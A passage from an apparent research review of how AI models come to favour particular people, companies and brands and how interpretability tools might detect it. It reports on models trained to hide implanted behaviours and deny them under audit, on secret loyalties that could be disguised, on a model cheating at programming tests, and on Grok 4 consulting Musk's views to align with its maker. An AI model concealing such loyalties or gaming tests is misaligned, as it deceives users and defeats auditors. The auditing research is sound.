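Here $m$ is the preference margin, $H$ is Halden and $C$ is the average of the control companies. If the loyal model's margins are 2.4 for $H$ and 1.0 for $C$, and the control model's are 1.3 and 1.0, the asymmetries are 1.4 and 0.3. Training for loyalty would then account for 1.1 of the loyal model's asymmetry, and the other 0.3 would come from what both models already associated with the name. A graph of the loyal model alone would not separate the two.

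### How internal tools compare with prompting

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned not to admit to it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Most of the others, such as flattering the user, don't concern an entity.

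An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 investigations per model for each set. None of the sets included attribution graphs. The tools that used the model's internals were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a vector to the model's activity to change its answers), and two ways of translating internal activity into words or predicted tokens.

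In the best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the target model's responses.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening already written | 51.6% |
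| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. With the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference if it had learned from example conversations. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points.

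Favouritism towards Anthropic researchers is the case closest to a name-swap test. The agent rarely discovered it through chat, and no internal tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

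Internal tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts by chat and eight times with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each.

These results are fairly weak evidence of how well attribution graphs would explain favouritism. The agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a researcher who has measured an asymmetry already knows the entity and has a prompt that shows the effect. Some failures also came from the agent rather than the tools. For example, on a model that cheats at programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

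For an auditor who doesn't yet know whom a model favours, though, prompting looks like the better place to start. Sheshadri and colleagues note in a summary of their work that ordinary chat often doesn't reveal the preference for Russia. A graph of an ordinary conversation would have the same problem, because it can only explain the answer the model gave.

All 56 models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the instructions in every test include that name. The preference for Russia could depend on features for PRISM-4, much as the bias features in the reward-model case depended on features for the Assistant. An easy way to check would be to build a second graph with the name removed from the instructions.

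### Must a loyal model represent its principal distinctly?

Loyalties should arguably be easier to find than other hidden behaviours. To serve a principal in situations that training didn't cover, a model has to identify the principal, predict what would help it, and give its interests more weight than anyone else's. The model should therefore contain a representation that distinguishes the principal from other entities, and the list of plausible principals is short enough to check.

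In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues agree that a loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders a place to start looking. But they warn that a representation that serves a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about an entity, and that a narrow loyalty may work through direct associations that leave little evidence.

Any capable model can distinguish Russia from France and say what each government wants, because it needs that knowledge to answer questions about the news. Finding features that respond only to Russia therefore does not seem to be evidence of loyalty to Russia. The evidence would have to come from how those features connect to the model's decisions. Suppose a model trained to favour Halden and an ordinary model both have a Halden feature with an activation of 4. If the feature's weight into the preference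 margin is 0.30 in the loyal model and 0.05 in the ordinary one, it contributes 1.2 to the first margin and 0.2 to the second. A search for Halden features would miss this difference, but attribution graphs could show it.

Narrow loyalties pose a different problem for the argument, which assumes that the model works out what would help its principal. A model can favour a name without doing so. LoyalLens found a preference that didn't depend on the principal's interests, and Lamerton and Roger's variant often encouraged action against the politician it was supposed to help. An auditor who looked for a representation of the principal's interests in such models might find nothing, even though the favouritism was real. The argument is stronger for a broad loyalty, which has to work in situations that nobody anticipated, but none of the models in this section clearly has one.

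The evidence so far is mixed on whether narrow loyalties leave little trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and keeps only the main direction of the difference. On the AuditBench models, this isolated the implanted behaviours, so the training had left a concentrated trace. But the method requires the original weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models fine-tuned for one behaviour may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour develops more diffusely.

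In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects whether internal tools can identify a model's quirk. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of the four internal tools they tried still varied widely between training methods. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers built it into one of the model's normal training stages instead of adding it afterwards. The main results leave out sparse autoencoders because they gave so little valid signal.

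Szablewski and colleagues didn't test attribution graphs either, but graphs also depend on features, so the same problem could affect them. If a graph correctly separates Lamerton and Roger's main models from the variant, that would be good evidence that the method can distinguish a person from a category, but much weaker evidence that it could find a loyalty that a commercial model picked up in ordinary training.

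## Grok, self-preference and brands: favouritism nobody is known to have implanted

Commercial models also favour particular people, companies and products, often with no evidence that anybody trained them to. The evidence on these preferences is behavioural, but it can still make some mechanisms more plausible than others and help researchers decide which graph would be worth building.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

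In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a chatbot that can search the web and Musk's social network X before it answers. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views first. The independent researcher Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

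Grok 4's answer depended on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The answer also varied between runs. When another user asked the original question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the news agency AFP found the same habit when it asked Grok 4 whether we should colonise Mars. The model began with Musk's latest posts. Asked about the New York mayoral election, it wrote that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". But it did not cite Musk at all in most of AFP's tests. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it also didn't cite him when asked about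 the best type of mango.

These are individual conversations, not a name-swap test. They show that Grok 4 consulted Musk's views, but not how often it did so or how much those views changed its answers.

Willison got Grok 4 to print its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation and the most obvious possible cause of the behaviour. The prompt did not mention Musk and asked for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it consulted Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion.

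xAI soon gave much the same explanation, which Willison (2025) recorded. When a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, according to The Decoder, a comment in the prompt had promised a fix to the underlying model as well.

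xAI has an interest in presenting the behaviour as an accident, but the difference between "you" and "one" fits its account. If the account is right, the favour belongs to a role, the owner of the model's maker, and Musk benefits because he fills it. However, the model's written reasoning in Willison's test gave Musk's "influence" as a reason to look him up, and a model that can search X might consult any very prominent user. Training could also have given Musk's name a special weight. The system prompt can't rule this out, because it shows only what xAI wrote there and not what the model learned in training.

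### Which step of a search to trace

An attribution graph for the token "Israel" might show that one of Musk's posts raised that token's logit, but not why Grok 4 had searched for his posts. By the time the model wrote "Israel", its context contained the search results and its own reasoning so far. The graph would treat all of this as input, just like the words the user typed.

That decision happened in earlier tokens, and each would need its own graph. A researcher can't simply join these graphs into one, because each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities and the search results came from a program outside the model.

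It would be better to trace the step where Musk's name first appears. In Willison's run, one query was "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The run that ended with "Palestine" included the same query with "Grok AI" in place of "Elon Musk". A researcher could therefore keep the text before the query fixed and trace the logit of "Elon" minus the logit of "Grok". Sampling many continuations from that point would show how often the model chooses each name.

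The rival explanations predict different graphs, and different results if the researcher replaces xAI with another company in the system prompt.

| Explanation | Path to "Elon" in the graph | Query after the maker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Favour toward a role | From features for the model's maker, through features for a company's owner | Names the new maker's owner |
| Dedicated pathway for Musk | From features specific to Musk, whoever made the model | Still names Musk |
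| Diffuse association | From features for fame, influence or frequent posting | Still names Musk, but other prominent users of X are also likely |

The search query may come too late in the trace to explain why the model favours Musk. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a trace in which the model wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". After a sentence like that, a search for Musk is almost certain to follow, so the researcher should instead graph the point where the sentence first names him. Any of these graphs requires the model's weights, which only xAI had in July 2025.

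A model can also favour brands through the search queries it writes. *The Popular Get More Popular* found that GPT-5.5 sometimes names popular brands in its first query, before it has received any results.

Stopping the searches might not remove a preference for Musk or his company. In November 2025 Grok praised Musk extravagantly on X, claiming among other things that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

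Finke and Casper's study of negative news stories provides better evidence. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 would mean that a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest. Three later Grok models averaged 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek's models, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's.

One of the stories was about Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts. Grok 4.3 called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user to change nothing. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, so it isn't typical. But their prompts included the story, so the model could answer without searching, which makes this favouritism easier to trace than Grok 4's behaviour in July 2025.

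### A preference that follows the model's identity

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports 72 experiments and gives much stronger evidence for a role. In the main task, a model receives a list of good words such as "love" and bad words such as "war", and writes either its own name or another name after each. The score is the share of words it pairs in its own favour, so 0.5 is neutral.

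On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for GPT over Gemini. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, it scored 0.53 against Gemini and 0.51 against Claude, neither reliably different from neutral. The website's system prompt apparently tells the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API does not. The researchers therefore added one line telling the model either its true identity or a competitor's.

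| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 0.979 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 0.380 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 0.852 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 0.963 | 0.949 |

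GPT-4o's preference reversed almost completely when the line identified it as Gemini. Gemini's preference for itself over GPT fell only to about neutral, but Gemini may not have fully adopted the false identity. When identified as ChatGPT, it still paired "me" words, such as "mine", with the name Gemini in 44% of cases. When it was identified as Claude, that share fell to 4%, and its preference for Gemini over Claude fell to 0.12.

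The chief executives' scores show that identity adds to existing associations without replacing them. Both models preferred Google's Pichai to OpenAI's Altman whichever identity they had. The researchers suggest differences in fame and status could explain this.

In the most telling experiment, models told that they were "Kingo", a fictitious model, favoured Kingo and its equally fictitious maker, Ramp AI. Training can't have built a pathway dedicated to Kingo, so the favouritism must have come from the role the prompt gave the name.

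Mentioning a name isn't enough to make models favour it, since the line "You are not ChatGPT" did not make them favour ChatGPT and often strengthened their preference for the other name. The researchers also doubt that the models were playing a part, because telling them to be neutral made little difference. This argument is weaker, since a model could play ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral. But even with no assigned identity, both models strongly paired words like "me" with good words. Perhaps they associate "me" with "good", and the identity line determines which name counts as "me".

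The word task probably exaggerates how strong the preference is. It forces a choice for every word, so a slight but consistent preference can produce a score near 1. When the models rated job candidates and technology proposals on seven-point scales, the differences were often less than a quarter of a point, though they significantly favoured the model's assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. In one of the larger effects, when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a Gemini-powered medical chatbot 0.15 points less safe than a GPT-powered one, but 0.55 points safer when told it was Gemini.

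A small preference can still affect advice. Betley and colleagues had a user choose between an interesting job and a duller, better-paid one at another company, and ask for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their work in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering the duller job, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The first token of the cited paper's title would be a good one to trace, because the model chooses its evidence there. Betley and colleagues did not vary Claude's identity, so it is unclear whether this preference depends on the role the model is given.

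### What a graph of a role would have to show

In the word task, a researcher could trace the logit difference between "GPT" and "Gemini" (GPT minus Gemini) after a word like "wonderful", once with each identity line. If the favour follows the role, the same "this is me" features should raise the difference when the line tells the model it is ChatGPT and lower it when the line tells the model it is Gemini. They should also work for Kingo. If the graphs instead contain separate features for GPT's and Gemini's good reputations, the identity line may just be activating one or the other, though this would not explain the result for Kingo.

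Suppressing the "me" features should bring the score close to 0.5 under both identities, while leaving the model able to say which assistant it is. The graph might not show how the model matches the name to the identity line, since that matching probably happens largely in attention. Researchers could still try this on Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, which also showed the preference and have public weights.

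There is some evidence that different roles share mechanisms for preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time. They used these choices to calculate how strongly it preferred each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the strength of preference from the residual stream.

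When they added the direction they had found at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, the chance that the model chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction had no effect. When the model played other characters, the same direction moved the average chance from about 5% to 95%. When the model played an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual order.

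The model seems to use partly the same representation of "preferred" for different characters, and the character helps determine what activates it. Self-preference could work similarly, with the identity line determining which name activates the shared direction. But these experiments used tasks, not companies. The sharing is also incomplete, as the probe's predictions for the evil character correlated at only 0.24 with that character's actual preferences. A graph could add the missing explanation of how a name activates the direction.

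Removing self-preference without damaging fair judgements may be difficult. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. They treated the majority verdict of three other models as correct. They then computed a vector from the average difference between Llama's biased and unbiased judgements and added it to the model's internal activity.

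| Llama's original choice | Choices that the vector reversed |
|---|---|
| Its own summary, wrongly | 97% |
| Its own summary, rightly | 87–93% |
| GPT-3.5's summary, rightly | 20–23% |

Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear mechanism. A simpler explanation of these numbers is that the vector pushes Llama away from its own summary whether or not that summary is better. An intervention on the features for Halden, the invented payroll company, could fail in the same way, replacing a bias towards Halden with one that makes the model reject it even when its bid is clearly the best.

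### How models acquire a taste in brands

A model can also favour an entity when no role is involved. Most models say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they tend to choose Brooks when asked to recommend brands and then pick one. *How Language Models Learn Taste* put such questions to 102 models in 42 categories. In 26 categories, the models' most common pick differed from the brand they most often named. For example, they named Chrome but picked Firefox, named WhatsApp but picked Signal, and named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines. Models from every major lab switched in this way, so one company's commercial interests are unlikely to explain it.

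Some open models come with saved versions from each stage of training, which can show when the switch develops. These models first learned to predict general text, then trained on example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows the probability of the brand that models tend to pick, relative to the brand they tend to name, when both are on a list.

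| Model | Before DPO | Change at DPO, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 58% | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57% | +16 | 7 to 25 |

The DPO data contained almost no brand recommendations that could have taught these choices directly. A search of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories found that the better answer recommended the picked brand in only three pairs, and the worse answer did in one. The change also extended beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% before any fine-tuning, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after DPO, with most of the increase matched by a fall in ketchup's probability.

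The model's preference for Brooks over Nike looks like a diffuse association produced by training. DPO may have strengthened a general tendency to recommend specialist or discerning choices, which happens to favour Brooks. Nobody seems to have rewarded the model for recommending Brooks itself. The associations existed before any fine-tuning, when Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but most often completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome.

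The brand preferences could come from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu's picks about 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. But a similar test on the two OLMo models found no clear movement toward a teacher model's choices, so the source remains uncertain.

The timing is also less certain than the table suggests. OLMo 3 7B had the largest change in probabilities, but when it picked from its own lists of recommendations, the share of the switched brand rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after the next stage, reinforcement learning. The other two models are therefore better starting points for tracing the effect of DPO, because their sampled answers agree better with their probabilities.

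A natural approach is to compare attribution graphs from before and after DPO for the logit of "Brooks" minus the logit of "Nike" following the words "I'd pick". If the preference is for specialist products in general, DPO should mainly strengthen the path from features for those products to the recommendation. A "specialist brand" feature would then add more to the logit difference at the same activation, even though the model had learned nothing new about Brooks.

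A good check is to test the same features on another category. If the features found with running shoes drive a general preference, suppressing them should also shrink Signal's lead over WhatsApp. If only the choice of shoes changes, the mechanism is narrower than the behaviour suggests. The researcher also has to check that the transcoder fits both versions of the model.

Preferences among information sources also seem to depend on context. Khan, Amani and colleagues gave models equivalent content under the names of different news outlets, journals and shops (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Features for medical expertise could produce this pattern if the recommendation depends on whether the source's expertise matches the subject,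 but a pathway that favoured the journal in every subject wouldn't.

Strong preferences also tended to be similar across the twelve models Khan and colleagues tested, perhaps because the models learned from much of the same web text. If models from unrelated developers all favour Halden, a shared reputation is therefore a more likely explanation than one developer's loyalty, though the developers could have used data from the same compromised source.

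### Why Claude recommends Claude

The models' shared taste in brands does not extend to AI assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other labs' models recommended it in 15%. The 15% roughly reflects Claude's general reputation among models, so most of the 92% needs another explanation.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* found that labs' models don't generally favour their makers' other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. This suggests that when Claude recommends itself, it is favouring itself rather than Anthropic's products in general, although loyalty to Anthropic remains possible. Claude might also recommend itself because it interprets a request for an assistant as a question about whether it can help.

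A researcher could test this by telling Claude that it is a different assistant. If Claude then recommends that assistant, the graph should contain the same "this is me" features as the word task. If Claude accepts the new identity but still recommends Claude, the researcher should look for a path from the name "Claude" to the recommendation.

### When a better product beats a known brand

Models can also favour a familiar brand, but perhaps only when little else distinguishes the products. Chu and Hou tested this by comparing one real brand with one invented brand and gradually improving the invented brand's product. When the specifications were identical, the invented brand won only about 4% to 6% of the time. With the smallest advantage they tested, it won 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients. By interpolation,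 a 7.3% price cut was enough for it to win half the time.

The brand may still have a large effect on the model despite these figures. If we treat each recommendation as a single choice between two names, a 5% chance for the invented brand corresponds to a logit margin of about 2.94 in favour of the real one, because $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$. A 70% chance corresponds to a margin of about 0.85 in favour of the invented brand. The smallest improvement in the product therefore shifted the margin by about 3.79, so recognition may still have contributed its full 2.94 and been outweighed.

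Alternatively, the model may use recognition only when it finds no difference in quality. A graph could distinguish these possibilities. If recognition is only a tiebreaker, features for a familiar brand should contribute less when the specifications differ. If the effects add up, those features should contribute about the same amount whether or not the rival is better. Larger advantages increased the invented brand's success only modestly, which suggests that the model responds more to which product is better than to how much better it is.

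The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the invented brand had the smallest advantage in rating, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. The researcher would therefore need a separate graph for each model.

Adding false claims of quality, such as a fabricated clinical trial, to the description made the invented brand win 73% of the time, even though the specifications were identical. But when all nine invented brands on a longer list made such claims, the real brand won 94% of the time, presumably because the claims no longer set any one competitor apart from the others.

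Familiarity may matter more when the evidence is harder to compare. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, models ranked five full product pages describing different products. Replacing a page's real brand with an invented one lowered its rank, even though the models had other information to use.

Chu and Hou's method provides a quick test for Halden before anyone builds a graph. The tester can make Halden's bid slightly more expensive than a control's and see whether the model still prefers it. If the preference disappears, familiarity is a plausible explanation. If the preference survives even when Halden's bid is clearly worse, it becomes more worthwhile to look for a dedicated pathway. The model could still be loyal to Halden if the preference disappears, because someone who wanted to hide that loyalty could train the model to favour Halden only in close contests.

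## Race, gender and party: measured biases followed inside the model

Researchers have measured models' biases on race, gender and political party, then changed parts of the models to see how those biases respond. These studies concern groups rather than one entity, and they don't use attribution graphs. They are still useful for studying favouritism, because a component can control a bias without being dedicated to it.

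### Job stereotypes in Gemma-2

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes about race and gender and still recognise both. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, lists of eight words and told it to write a label after each. It had to label lists of first names by race or gender, and lists of jobs, such as "engineer" and "janitor", by race, gender or level of education.

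The names have expected answers, and the model gave them 94.9% of the time for race and 87.3% for gender. A job title doesn't have a race, so an unbiased model should spread its labels evenly. Shan and Mueller measured the departure from an even spread with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_{c}P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers with label $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share that label should have. For race and gender, $R(c)$ is the same for every label, and for education it comes from US employment statistics. A job that the model always assigns to the same one of the four races scores 2, and an even spread scores 0. Gemma's average score for race was 0.910.

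### Choosing features by attribution or correlation

To find features to remove, Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders and two different rankings. The attribution ranking estimates how much the label's log-probability would change if a feature were switched off:

$$\log p(y\mid f)-\log p(y\mid f=0)$$

The correlation ranking orders features by how closely their activation tracks a particular label across many examples. This can differ from how much a feature affects whether the model writes that label. A feature that recognises Asian names correlates with the label "Asian" even if the model doesn't use it to write the label, whereas a feature for writing lists may make every label more likely without tracking any of them.

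They then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero at the word being labelled. In the table, "found on" is the task they used to choose the features.

| Features found on | Ranking | Name accuracy | Change in job bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +24% |
| Race of jobs | Attribution | 94.9% → 94.3% | −23% |
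| Race of jobs | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11% |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4% |
| Education for jobs | Attribution | not applicable | +75% |
| Education for jobs | Correlation | not applicable | −31% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that the biases come from mechanisms specific to each task, not from one demographic marker that the model uses everywhere. Two results support this, and together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. Removing the attribution features weakened the stereotypes but left name recognition almost intact, while removing the correlation features found on jobs damaged name recognition without weakening the stereotypes. If a single "Asian" marker produced both the label for a name and the stereotype about a job, removing it should have damaged both.

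Education showed the opposite result. Without its attribution features, the model fell back on "Bachelor" for many jobs. It had labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25%, and now it wrote "Bachelor" every time. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". Removing the correlation features brought the answers closer to the employment statistics on average, but it did not improve the labels for lawyers, whose share of "Doctoral" labels fell from 100% to 43%.

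Removing features for one bias can also worsen another. Removing the features that attribution found for the race of jobs raised the education score from 1.692 to 2.018, and removing those it found for the gender of jobs raised it to 2.266.

### Were the removed features about race?

The gender result is weaker than the 6% reduction suggests. Each job appeared in only about eight prompts, and almost all of the reduction comes from three jobs: cook, CEO and supervisor. Each of these changes is the size we would expect if one answer had switched gender, so the overall effect may amount to three changed answers. The race result is stronger, with large reductions for engineers, sheriffs, developers and cashiers, although the bias grew for janitors and carpenters.

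It is also unclear what the attribution features represent. Shan and Mueller describe five, which respond to numbers, dates, programming syntax and scientific procedures. They suggest that the model associates formal or technical language with certain groups and uses it as a proxy for competence. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model follow the rigid list format that the prompts demand. The ranking would favour such features because it is based on the probability of the label the model wrote, not on that label's lead over the others.

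If so, removing these features could weaken stereotypes simply by disturbing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Asian" leads the other labels by 5 logits for the name Chakravarthy, while "White" leads by only 0.5 for "engineer". A disturbance of 1 logit could change the second answer but not the first. Removing random features would have tested this, but Shan and Mueller report no such comparison. For race, removing the correlation features damaged name recognition, which counts against this explanation because it shows that the effect depends on which features are removed.

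In one further check, the model had to write the label before the word, and removing race features by any of the methods increased racial bias and made name recognition worse. Either the mechanism depends on word order, or the method found different things in the two formats. Another check used 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, including 240 where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the job. Removing attribution features for gender raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6% and left accuracy on the other 480 nearly unchanged, so the improvement came where a stereotype was causing errors. But removing the correlation features raised accuracy on the 240 almost as much, to 78.6%, so this test gives little reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

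### When a stereotype shares parts with a fact

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found much less separation. It compared gender stereotypes, such as "nurse" leading to "she", with facts about word meaning, such as "sister" leading to "she". For each task, it searched two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, for the smallest circuit (a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs) that reproduced at least 80% of the behaviour.

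The circuits were largely interchangeable. In Llama, the circuit for guessing a person's gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance when a pronoun in the prompt revealed the gender. Both tasks also need general machinery for answering a question about gender, and each circuit will contain it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that stereotype and fact are the same inside the model.

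In a more direct test, Veloso and Schütze set to zero the 50 neurons in Llama that most influenced stereotyped answers. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the factually correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The second drop would not show up on a benchmark that contains only stereotypes, so the intervention would look like a success.

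The disagreement with Shan and Mueller may arise partly because the studies removed different parts of the model. Neurons mix concepts, so removing a neuron can damage both a fact and a stereotype even when the two use separate features. The studies also used different models, and knowing that Lakshmanan is probably a man's name is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that a sister is female. Even so, *GKnow* is a good reason to check, as in the suppression test proposed earlier, that the model keeps its facts about Halden, the invented payroll company.

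### Bias circuits in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, asked how concentrated and how stable such circuits are. They studied Llama-2 (2023) and two sizes of GPT-2 (2019). These models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers may not carry over, but the study tests whether the same circuit appears when the names or the wording change, which most other studies skip.

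To measure nationality bias, the researchers used prompts such as "Afghan people are so", covering 224 nationalities. A separate program judged whether each of the ten most likely next words made the sentence positive or negative. To measure gender bias, they used prompts that described a person in one of 320 jobs making a mistake, and compared the probabilities of male and female words.

They ranked the connections, or edges, between the model's heads and MLPs by edge attribution patching. The method estimates how much the measured bias $L$ would change if one edge carried the activity from a neutral prompt instead of the real one:

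$$\left|L(x\mid e\leftarrow e_{\text{neutral}})-L(x)\right|$$

The neutral prompt replaced the nationality with "Emirati" or the job with "broadcaster", because the models showed little bias about either. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this for every edge.

Chandna and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the biases are highly localised. To cut the bias by 90%, they had to disable the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. These seem to be shares of all edges. If so, they disabled about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, which would probably disrupt almost anything the model does. The highest-ranked edge for nationality in both GPT-2 models runs from the last MLP to the output, a route that presumably matters for most predictions.

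The edges differed little between nationalities the model described positively and those it described negatively. We should expect this if one general mechanism handles every nationality and the information passing through it determines the tone. A researcher who looked only at the Afghan prompts might have mistaken this general mechanism for one specific to describing Afghans negatively.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompt left little overlap between the top edges. Replacing "mistake" with "miracle" in the gender prompt left substantial overlap, even though it changes the meaning much more, perhaps because the sentence kept its structure. Adding "As expected," also changed the models' behaviour. The number of nationalities that GPT-2 Small described positively rose from 92 to 141, while in GPT-2 Large it fell from 139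 to 69. Some of the instability in the circuits may therefore reflect a change in the bias itself.

When Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, the bias stayed about the same, but the edges that mattered for it changed. A component that explains favouritism in one version of a model may therefore not explain it in the next.

Nationality and gender bias had few important edges in common, but biases can still occur together in models' behaviour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models with paired résumés, found that models favouring Black-sounding names also tend to favour female ones. The same training could produce both preferences through separate parts of a model, so a correlation in behaviour isn't evidence of a shared circuit.

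To see what else the edges do, Chandna and colleagues disrupted the top 400 in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They then tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on finding names in text.

| Model | Bias | Change in bias | Grammar test | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
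| GPT-2 Large | Nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, with "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality, with "As expected," | −35.4% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Llama-2 | Gender | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

The edges in the first row affect the bias but aren't dedicated to it, because two unrelated abilities also depend on them. The fifth row looks better, because the bias fell by a third with almost no loss in the other abilities tested. But two tests aren't enough to show that these edges do nothing else, and the model probably uses them for every nationality.

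### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for political party in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of an open model from Meta. When asked directly, the model named the tweet author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. A linear probe on layer 18 did much better. Given one tweet from each party, it scored the Republican one higher about 94.5% of the time.

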